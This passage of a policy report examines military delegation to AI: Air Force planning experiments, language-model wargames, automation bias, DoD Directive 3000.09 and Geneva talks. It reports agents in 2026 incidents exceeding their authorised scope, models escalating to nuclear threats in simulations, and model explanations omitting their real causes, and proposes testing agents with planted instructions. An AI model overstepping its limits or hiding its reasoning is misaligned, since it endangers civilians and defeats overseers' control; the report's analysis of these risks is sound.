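METR's numbers suggest that errors aren't spread evenly across tasks. If a model failed at a constant rate for every hour of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The ratio was a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and less than a tenth in the first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. Models seem to find some tasks too difficult however short they are, while completing others that take a person most of a day. A commander would want to know which tasks are which, and the average success rate doesn't show that.

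Researchers at Brazil's Aeronautics Institute of Technology have proposed a system of AI agents to support military decisions (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026, *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*). They cite studies in which agents did well on short tasks and much worse on long ones. The agents planned badly, lost track of earlier information or built on their own mistakes. In the proposed system, specialised agents correlate sensor data, compare forces and suggest countermeasures, but a person must approve any recommendation that would affect weapons or operations. The researchers have not built the system, so their proposal is evidence of what cautious designers think agents need, not of how agents perform.

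### The Air Force's planning experiments

The most specific public evidence on military planning comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. Software developers work next to air battle managers, the officers and enlisted personnel who direct aircraft and assign weapons to targets. They build a tool for one step of that work and test it in a simulation. In the first experiment, in spring 2025, crews ran a scenario with their existing tools and later a similar one with the prototypes, according to ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment*. Because crews used the prototypes second, some of any improvement could come from practice.

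The Air Force has published more about the next two:

| | DASH-2, July 2025 | DASH-3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose the best weapon for a target | Draft a full course of action |
| Developers | Six companies, one Air Force team | Six companies, one Air Force team |
| Human time | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Machine time | Under 10 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Valid human answers | No figure published | 48% |
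| Valid machine answers | About 70% for one company | 97% for the best tool |

DASH-2 compared crews working alone with crews that had the new tools, on about 20 problems. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) described the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. It added that a single adjustment would have raised one company's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, but the higher figure is an estimate.

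Officials disagree about the size of the gain. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, told DefenseScoop, which watched part of the event, that the machines were 16 times faster (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, 2025). Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the same team, recalled that the machines took about eight seconds and the crew 16 minutes, which would make the machines about 120 times faster. He also recalled that the machines produced ten options and the crew three, a much smaller ratio than the thirtyfold increase in the official account.

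General Claude was franker than the official account about the quality of the machine's options. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said they "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, he said a tool might recommend a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from it. He expected that a person would have to check the options for the foreseeable future. Unless the tool ranks them well, three hundred options per problem are of little use to a crew that must find the bad ones. The published accounts don't give the most useful figure, how often the top-ranked option was valid.

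The DASH-3 experiment produced the figures that supporters of military AI are most likely to cite. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting Navy ship. Deb Henley, who works in public affairs for the wing that hosts the experiments, reported the official results in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The Air Force judged 48% of the human plans "viable and tactically valid", compared with 97% of the plans from the best tool. Ohlund's team looked for hallucinations and found none.

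The Air Force judged the plans itself, and the people who announced the results also run the programme. Henley doesn't define "viable" or say how many plans the judges examined, or whether they knew which ones came from a machine. The number of plans matters because a score of 97% could mean 32 valid plans out of 33, which would be consistent with a true rate as low as about 84%. Comparing the best of several tools with typical human performance also favours the machines, because the top score in a small test is usually partly due to luck. Average figures for all the tools would have been more informative.

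In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund added several caveats. The organisers had deliberately taken the crews outside their usual training, given them about 20 pages of documents to read beforehand, and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also had to use unclassified stand-ins for the data and networks they knew. The tools received the same documents, but the company behind the 97% score had first cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The crews' 48% is therefore a poor estimate of how well experienced planners do in their own headquarters, and the 97% depends on data preparation that a staff in combat may have no time to do.

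DASH-3 also can't show that developers had solved the problem General Claude described. The simulation didn't fully include weather, and organisers announced its effects manually, such as an airfield closure, so a tool that ignored clouds might still have passed.

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward a plan that units can carry out. If software did all 13 steps independently and got each one right 97% of the time, the whole plan would be right only about 67% of the time. Having people check the work between steps would raise that figure, but then the software would no longer be unsupervised.

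In May 2026 the Air Force began an experiment called MASH, for Multi-DASH, which connected three tools that recommended what to do about a target, matched weapons to that action, and added supporting forces such as tankers. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund reported that early trends were similar to past successes but analysis was still under way. He gave no error rates, which would show whether mistakes in one tool carry over into the next.

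One captain said that a job that had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier was now so quick that they could do five or six. According to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, he and his colleagues were both users and expert evaluators, and the developers sat behind them, changing the software in response to their comments. This is a sensible way to improve a tool but a weak way to test it, because the evaluators have helped to build what they are judging. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes the design of a further DASH in July 2026 but gives no numerical results.

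It is also unclear how much DASH tested general-purpose models. The Air Force has not named the companies and describes their products as "microservices", each written for one function. Ohlund mentioned the risk that large language models might misunderstand military jargon, so some tools probably contained them, but others may have relied on ordinary route-planning and optimisation software. The experiments are good evidence that software can give a staff more options sooner. They provide little evidence about whether one model could do a planner's whole job, and none about letting it act on its plans, because people made every final decision.

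### Models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested general-purpose models more directly by having them lead fictional nations. In each game, eight copies of the same model each ran a nation for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. All five escalated to some extent, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. The researchers did not have people play the same game for comparison.

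In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024), 214 national security experts played in teams through a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and the researchers had language models simulate the same discussions and choices. The experts and the models agreed on many broad matters, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected them significantly. Describing the players as strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made surprisingly little difference to the simulated decisions, and a model that can't represent how different people would react is a poor guide to what an enemy commander will do.

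Every model in both studies is now several generations old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) uses models from 2025. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games over 329 turns, covering seven kinds of crisis. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that were described only in words and ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

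In 95% of the games, at least one side went past the point that Payne set for tactical nuclear use. The models differed in how far they climbed:

| Model | Passed the tactical threshold | Passed the threshold for strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages in the last column come from three cases. Only Gemini 3 Flash chose all-out war. In both of GPT-5.2's cases, the model chose a lower option, and a random "accident" that Payne had built into the game raised it to all-out war. Even so, no model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated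 only 25% of the time.

The tactical column may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne gave each option a number, with tactical use starting at 450 and a threat of strategic attack at 850. A model that went straight to the threat would count as having passed 450 without using a nuclear weapon. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the strategic threat and explained that it wanted to stay "below actual nuclear use". The 95% figure is therefore better evidence that the models were willing to escalate to nuclear threats or use than that they were willing to launch.

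For anyone testing these models, Payne's most worrying result is that GPT-5.2 escalated much further when the scenario set a final turn. It was restrained in open-ended games and lost all four against the other two models, but it won six of the eight games with a deadline. A tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have called it cautious. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not be the whole cause. With so few games, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time.

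### What simulations can show about war

A model's behaviour in Payne's games depends heavily on a few paragraphs of text, and Payne used them to strongly encourage boldness. He described one of the leaders as tolerant of risk, and some scenarios warned that "this opportunity may not come again", which the models quoted as a reason to press ahead. An officer would also respond to such a briefing, but would still know things that weren't in it, such as what the last war did to the officer's own family.

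Other work supports that criticism. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) noted that Payne had run all his simulations in English, and found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese. An army that tested a model in one language and used it in another could therefore get quite different advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed what models decided.

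That benchmark is designed to measure this kind of instability. It covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation, and puts models in the position of real states. It repeats each scenario with the answers in random order, and adds single sentences of framing to otherwise identical versions. Repeated runs will show whether a model recommends restraint only when it is the first answer on the list. In an older benchmark, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), Jensen and colleagues put 400 expert-written scenarios to seven models. Qwen2 72B and two others recommended significantly more escalation than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models also tended to recommend less escalation and intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

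Benchmarks of this kind measure tendencies rather than skill, because crises rarely have an agreed right answer. A model that always recommends restraint would look safe, but following its advice might lead an ally to lose territory. A consistent bias is easier for a commander to manage than an unstable one, because staff can learn to correct for it.

The models also face no consequences when a simulated city is destroyed, and they may well treat the game as fiction. Human wargames have the same defect, and armed forces have run them for two centuries without believing that players behave exactly as they would in war. Historians can compare human wargames with real wars, but general-purpose models have no wartime record to compare. Payne suggests that models may not share the horror that has helped to keep people from using nuclear weapons since 1945, though he also points out that luck may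 have played a part.

Without a human baseline, a reader can't tell whether Payne's 95% figure reflects the models or the game. Experienced officials given the same scenarios, briefings and territory to win might have escalated nearly as much. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) offers some evidence that they wouldn't have. It studied records of American wargames from the Cold War and found that senior players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Those were different games with different rules, so they can't settle the question. Of the three studies of models, only the one by Lamparth and colleagues put people and models through the same crisis. It found that they agreed in some ways and differed in others, a much less dramatic result than Payne's headline figure.

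Simulations are better at revealing what a model might do than how often it would do it. One game in which a model chooses all-out nuclear war is enough to show that its training doesn't rule the choice out. Finding that it does so in 7% of games indicates very little about how often it would do so in a real crisis, where the facts would differ, deliberations would be longer and people would take part. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The more realistic danger is that a staff under pressure asks a model for options and the model offers only ways to escalate.

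### The work that the evidence covers

The link between generality and longer independent action is strongest in software, where the same models that became better at many tasks also became able to finish longer ones. The military work closest to METR's tasks is writing code, analysing data and finding weaknesses in computer networks. An agent can usually check whether it has broken into a test network and try another way if it hasn't. On a real network, defenders may notice the first attempt and make the second much harder.

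In the 2026 incidents, laboratories' agents exceeded their authorised scope. This matters to a commander because limits on targets and areas protect civilians and friendly troops only if the agent keeps to them. A time horizon doesn't measure whether an agent keeps to its limits, because it is based on whether the agent completed the task. An agent that reaches its objective by attacking a third country's server could count as a success.

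For planning, the evidence supports using software to draft options from well-prepared data for people to check. DASH suggests that this can save a lot of time, and staff who reject a bad option lose only the minute spent reading it. Without staff to check them, bad options could be sent out as orders. No published experiment has let a model plan an operation and send out the orders alone, even in simulation, so the error rate for doing so is unknown.

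The evidence covers little of the work for which defence researchers originally wanted general intelligence. METR's tasks don't include directing a unit for several days while an enemy feeds the model false reports, and DASH gave its tools a well-organised briefing package. The war games do include deception, but only between models that exchange a few sentences per turn. No published study compares a current model with experienced officers on a long operation in which the radio fails, the map is wrong and some of the prisoners are lying.

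Braga and colleagues propose a better test, using a simulated joint exercise. Evaluators would compare an agent's recommendations with experts' plans, attack the agent with planted instructions, and record how often it drifted from its assigned task. They would also record how often people overrode it and how long each approval took, and report its reliability separately for short and long tasks. The override rate would be especially useful because it directly estimates how many errors would have gone through without human checks.

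## Will more capable systems be given more authority?

If people almost never overrode an agent's recommendations, a commander would have a good reason to stop approving them one by one. Greater ability could then lead to greater authority, which is the last step in the argument that generality leads to delegation. But the close-in gun was given authority although it does only one narrow task, and armed forces still require people to approve plans from far more capable software. Commanders also hand decisions to machines because they are short of time, radio contact or people, or because they fear a faster rival.

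### Why commanders delegate

A ship's crew may have too little time to decide. Radar can't see a missile skimming the waves until it comes over the horizon, at a distance in kilometres of about

d ≈ 4.1 × (√h_r + √h_m)

where h_r and h_m are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. A radar 20 metres up can first see a missile flying at 5 metres from about 27 kilometres away. The missile would arrive in about 90 seconds at 300 metres a second, or 30 seconds at 900. A close-in gun with a reach of 1.5 kilometres has five seconds to stop the slower missile and less than two to stop the faster one. A sailor who needs ten seconds to judge the situation can't help with that shot, and a machine with a broad understanding of the world would have little advantage over a simple one.

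Jamming creates a different problem, because a person may have plenty of time to decide but no way to send the decision. Commanders must therefore settle beforehand what a drone may do when its link fails. They delegate very little if it may only fly home or continue to the target its pilot marked, but if it may search for another target, they delegate the choice of whom to attack. Controlling the drone through a fibre-optic cable reduces the need to delegate, because radio jamming does not affect the cable. Generality matters more the longer a system is out of contact, since a boat on its own for a month will meet more unexpected situations than a drone on its own for ten seconds.

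Armed forces may also have more machines than their operators can watch. If each drone needs 30 seconds of an operator's attention every five minutes, one operator could in theory manage ten, but would never have a free moment. Missy Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested this kind of limit in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), asking 42 US Navy personnel to monitor 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent targets. With 16 missiles, the operators performed significantly worse and lost track of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance falls once people are busy more than about 70% of the time, which would limit the operator in the example to seven drones.

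At that ratio, 100,000 drones in the air at once would need more than 14,000 operators. DoD is unlikely to fly so many together soon, but it is reorganising itself to field them in large numbers. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new headquarters that would bring the services' scattered drone programmes together and begin work by October 2027. The memo adds that if Congress doesn't pass the necessary laws, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", which means giving powers to the command, not to machines. A lack of money could slow the growth in drone numbers. Senate appropriators have proposed $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, compared with the $53.6 billion that the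 administration wants for Drone Dominance.

Fear of a rival can push commanders to delegate even if none of these shortages exists yet. In targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, the Pentagon wrote that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. It also warned of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and called for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but didn't supply them. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Close-in guns select and strike targets autonomously, so the statement can be accurate only if "AI" excludes their older software.

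### Weighing error against delay

A simple rule combines these pressures. Let L be the cost of a wrong decision, p_m and p_h the chances that the machine and the person get it wrong, and D the cost of waiting for the person. A commander who wants the smallest expected loss should delegate when

p_m × L < p_h × L + D

Suppose a wrong decision does 100 units of harm, and the machine is wrong 2% of the time and the person 1%. If waiting for the person adds 3 units, perhaps because a missile is on its way, the expected harm is 2 if the machine decides and 1 + 3 = 4 if the person does, so the machine should decide. If waiting adds only 0.1, because a staff has all afternoon to choose which bridge to bomb, the expected harm if the person decides falls to 1.1, so the person should decide. In this example, the machine should decide whenever waiting adds more than 1 unit of harm, even though it makes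 twice as many mistakes.

The answer also changes if the machine improves. If its error rate fell to 1%, it would match the person, and even slight harm from delay would favour using the machine. The rule therefore supports giving more capable machines more authority, but only when they are more capable at the decision in question. Learning ten more languages, for example, doesn't make a model better at telling a tank from a tractor. Greater generality would strengthen the case for delegation if it helped the machine handle unusual cases, such as a tractor towing a gun.

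How much a force loses by waiting also depends on what the enemy does. Suppose each of two opposing forces loses 0.5 by waiting, as long as both keep people in charge. Each then expects a total loss of 1.5, less than the 2 it would lose by delegating. If one force comes to believe, even wrongly, that its rival has delegated, and that being slower would raise its own loss from waiting to 3, it will delegate, because 2 is less than the total of 4 it would otherwise expect to lose. The rival then has the same reason to delegate if it has not already done so. Both forces end up losing 2, although both would have preferred to lose 1.5.

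Game theorists call this an assurance game. It is less hopeless than an arms race in which each side gains by moving first, because a force that could confirm its rival's restraint would have no reason to delegate. But if the advantage of moving first exceeded 0.5, each side would delegate whatever the other did. Inspectors would also struggle to confirm restraint, since an army could switch a weapon from human approval to automatic fire by changing its software.

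### Unfamiliar cases and shared faults

The rule treats the machine's 2% error rate as known, but testers can measure it only in the situations they try. Suppose the machine is wrong 30% of the time in situations unlike its tests, which make up a fraction f of the cases it meets. Its expected loss becomes

100 × [0.02 × (1 − f) + 0.30 × f] = 2 + 28f

With a delay penalty of 3, the machine loses its advantage once more than about 7% of cases are unfamiliar. This assumes the person's error rate stays at 1%, which favours the person, because people also do worse in unfamiliar situations. The commander doesn't know what fraction of cases will be unfamiliar (f), and the enemy will try to raise it. A machine that recognised these cases and passed them to a person would be much easier to trust with the rest, but it would need a working link to that person.

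The rule also considers one decision at a time, whereas copies of a machine can share a fault. If 1,000 machines are all wrong together in 2% of situations, the average cost is 2,000, the same as if their errors were independent, but it comes as a loss of 100,000 in those few situations. A thousand wrong attacks in one night could do more harm than the same number spread over years. If they also brought a neutral country into the war at a further cost of 1,000,000, the expected loss would rise to

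0.02 × (100,000 + 1,000,000) = 22,000

This is eleven times the figure a commander would get by adding up the machines one by one. Commanders can reduce the danger by limiting how many machines may attack before a person checks the results, or by running different software on different units. A limit brings back some of the delay that delegation was meant to avoid, but it lets people find a fault after ten attacks instead of a thousand.

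### Approval as a formality

Many commanders would rather keep a person in charge and let the machine recommend. Whether this reduces the loss depends on how many bad recommendations the person catches. In the example where delay adds 3 to the expected loss, the total is 1 + 3 = 4 if the person catches half of the machine's errors, and 1.8 + 3 = 4.8 if the person catches only a tenth. In the second case, the force accepts the full delay but gets very little human judgement. Both totals are higher than the expected loss of 2 when the machine acts alone.

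Experiments give good reason to worry about the second case, although few published ones have used serving soldiers. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional airline pilots in a flight simulator and gave them a false warning of an engine fire, which the other instruments contradicted. Every pilot who received the warning shut down the healthy engine. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a set of gauges, some with the help of a usually reliable computer aid. When the aid failed to point out certain events, the students using it noticed only 59% of them, compared with 97% for students who had no aid.

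Other experiments used military decisions but civilian participants. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues showed people images of possible enemies and civilians in a simulated drone mission. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds more often than not, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from either a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly too suspicious of it, while people with a little knowledge relied on it too much. The bias levelled off among those who knew most.

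Training might reduce automation bias, but probably not enough. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed decades of experiments, found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions can't prevent it. Soldiers may behave differently from laboratory volunteers because they live with the consequences of a mistake. But they are also more tired and have less time, which makes it harder to check a machine's answer.

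In 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado. Within two weeks, a Patriot battery also destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre recounts that the system had reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, and that an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. Nobody ordered the battery to fire, but it was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The officers were formally in control, but they didn't know that the order would make the battery fire.

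### DARPA's In the Moment programme

In the Moment, a DARPA programme announced in 2022, studies when people should be willing to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm. DARPA chose to study this in medical triage, where medics with too few supplies must decide whom to treat first. Experienced medics often disagree about such cases, so an algorithm can't be scored against agreed correct answers.

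Researchers on the programme instead try to identify the attributes that lead a trusted medic to choose one patient over another, such as a willingness to take risks. They then build algorithms they can adjust to match those attributes. Evaluators show the resulting decisions to other medical experts without revealing whether a human or an algorithm made them, and ask whether the experts would delegate to that decision-maker. DARPA planned to start with small units treating a few casualties and move on to mass-casualty events.

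Some of the algorithms are general-purpose models. In *Language Models Are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), Hu, Ray and colleagues wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness and moral desert (the idea that some people deserve help more than others). They used written instructions to make open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, favour one attribute or another. The models needed no retraining, so an army could in principle give each unit an algorithm that imitated the unit's senior medic.

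This approach allows for disagreement among experts, but it measures willingness to delegate, which the experiments on automation bias suggest can be excessive. An algorithm that matches a medic's values will also copy that medic's mistakes. Evidence that more patients survived would be a stronger reason to delegate, though survival is much harder to measure in a simulation. In the Moment suggests that people may hand over a decision to a machine because its choices reflect their priorities, not because it is more capable than they are.

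### The directive's reviews and waivers

In the United States, Directive 3000.09 is the main check on giving weapons the authority to choose targets. Basumallik and colleagues describe two senior reviews for weapons that the directive doesn't exempt. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve a weapon before formal development. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must then approve it before forces use it in operations. Among other things, the reviewers look for evidence that the weapon will stay within the time and area set by its commander, and will stop or request help if it can't.

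These officials can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the reviews for an urgent military need, but a legal review is still required. A waiver makes sense if an enemy weapon is killing troops and a counter to it is ready. But urgency raises the chance that a weapon will be used in conditions nobody tested it in, so a waiver can remove the reviews when the weapon's error rate is least certain.

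Congress has gradually required DoD to disclose more about this process. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires DoD to brief Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act added annual reports until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that DoD approves and deploys. Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires a written notice within 30 days of each waiver, with an unclassified account of the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Congress gets the notice after the waiver has taken effect, and section 1061 gives it no power to block the waiver. Basumallik and colleagues point out that DoD doesn't have to report an extension, so a six-month waiver could last for years without further notice to Congress.

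NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum that gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive, also requires a review every year. The update must account for advances in AI and ensure "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. The deadline was September 3, but as of early December DoD does not appear to have published a replacement for the 2023 version. It may have finished a revision without releasing it, since the new targeting doctrine took effect in April and became known only when Bloomberg reviewed it in June. The 2024 law should at least ensure that the defence committees learn of a change within a month.

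### The bills for fiscal 2027

Both chambers have written rules on autonomous weapons into their versions of the next defence act. The texts differ in how much they would leave to DoD:

| Subject | House text | Senate committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | DoD must update it within a year | Puts its review process into law |
| Human role | DoD must be able to identify who authorises, supervises and ends the use of force | Operators must be able to supervise the system, step in and take manual control |
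| Failures | A reporting programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Faster adoption | A framework for deploying new models rapidly | A department-wide system for deploying AI agents |

The entries on the directive come from Basumallik and colleagues and from the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The entries on adoption come from MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* and its report on the Senate committee's bill.

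The Senate text is stricter about control, but it doesn't oppose autonomous weapons and urges DoD to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would require systems to record how they selected targets, and would ban AI and autonomy from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Software could still help choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to ban in a separate bill. DoD's operational testing office would have to make sure that autonomous weapons work as expected against an enemy that adapts. According to the Arms Control Association, the administration has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

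Neither text clearly settles what happens to waivers. The Senate committee's version repeats the directive's standard of appropriate human judgement but doesn't mention the waiver process, as Basumallik and colleagues note. If that version became law, DoD lawyers might have to decide whether the deputy secretary could still waive requirements that Congress had imposed.

The House narrowly passed its bill on July 22, 2026. The Senate has never debated its own, because a vote to begin debate failed on July 14 by 50 votes to 46, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Democrats objected to the total budget and to military action against Iran, not to the rules on AI. Congressional staff began to merge the two texts in September anyway. The law firm Holland & Knight predicted in Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*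 (2026) that neither chamber would vote on a compromise before December, and that the act would probably pass after leaders removed or changed some partisan provisions. Negotiations were still under way on November 28, according to Huber (2026) in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?* Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which gives some of them a reason to wait.

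### Who does the checking

Rules also need people to apply them. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed how DoD oversees Responsible AI, its programme for making AI lawful, safe and trustworthy. DoD officials told GAO that as of February 2026 the department had 378 AI "use cases", meaning specific situations in which it uses AI. Those GAO examined included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

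The office that oversees responsible use had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by that month, or one person for every 126 use cases, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). This ratio overstates the shortage in one respect, because the services and agencies have their own designated leads and carry out most of the checks themselves. But they rely on the central office for guidance. GAO recommended that DoD address the staffing problem and specify the roles and meeting frequency of the forum where officials settle disputes about responsible use.

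GAO reports that the DoD division responsible for assessing whether AI systems are trustworthy must also speed up their adoption and streamline policy barriers. Its parent, the chief digital and AI office, used to report to the deputy defence secretary, but since August 2025 has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering. These arrangements could work well if testers find problems early and engineers fix them, but they work badly when a tester needs to reject a system, because the tester's own office is supposed to get it into use.

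Counting use cases suits narrow systems better than general ones. A vehicle detector has one use, and an auditor can check whether it works. Three months after GAO's count, Cameron Stanley reported more than 60,000 AI agents on GenAI.mil. If the list of use cases includes that platform, a single entry may cover thousands of agents doing different jobs.

### The talks in Geneva

International rules are even further from completion. At a November conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, states discussed the kind of treaty the ICRC wants. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The convention works by consensus,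 so even one opponent can block a decision.

On November 21 the conference gave a group of government experts two more years to write an "instrument". The experts may recommend that it become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but states haven't committed to one. Before the conference, the group had agreed on elements of a possible text but hadn't settled its legal status, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

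According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The new mandate goes further than an agreement to keep talking, because the experts must now produce a text. Countries that want faster progress could also negotiate elsewhere. In October, 163 states supported a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. A treaty without the main arms producers would still put some pressure on them, as the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines did, but it wouldn't bind the forces most likely to delegate authority to AI systems.

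The talks concern only autonomous weapons, so they would not cover a planning model whose suggestions an officer approves, even if the officer approves every one.

### Agents without a fixed function

Directive 3000.09 and the Geneva talks both assume that officials can point to a weapon and describe what it does. That is easy with a close-in gun. Suppose instead that an officer tells an AI agent to keep enemy trucks off a bridge until morning. The agent might study video, move surveillance drones, order ammunition and propose targets for an artillery battery. If a person chooses each target, the agent is decision support. If the officer approves in advance any truck that the agent identifies on the bridge, the agent and the battery together select and engage targets, which makes them an autonomous weapon under the directive, although neither would be one alone. Officials who reviewed the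 agent as office software and the guns as ordinary artillery would miss this.

Decisions that involve no weapon can also have lethal results. An agent that manages fuel might send the last tanker to one brigade and leave another unable to retreat. The directive doesn't cover that decision because the agent isn't a weapon system, and for the same reason it wouldn't cover most decisions about repairs, medical evacuation or radio frequencies.

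The directive also calls for testers to repeat their checks after significant changes. That is reasonable for a gun that gets new software every few years, but hard to reconcile with Hegseth's 30-day rule for new models. An officer can also change an agent's job without any new software, just by typing a different order.

The Senate's proposed records of target selection would help investigators see what data an agent used, but might not reveal why it chose a target. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always the first option. This pushed the models toward the first option on new questions, yet their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. An agent's stated reason for attacking a truck could leave out its real cause in the same way. The House's requirement to name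 the responsible people is easier to apply, since somebody always gives the agent its order, but it doesn't ensure that this person understands what the agent will do.

Officials could write rules for specific actions instead of whole systems. An agent might be free to read maps and draft plans, need approval to move a drone, and have no access to weapons. Engineers would have to enforce those limits outside the model, because agents in the 2026 incidents went beyond the scope their operators had authorised. An agent without credentials for the artillery network can't order a fire mission by itself, whatever it concludes about the trucks. But an administrator could add those credentials in a minute. That change might create an autonomous weapon that needs two senior reviews, and the administrator might not realise this because nobody had built anything new.
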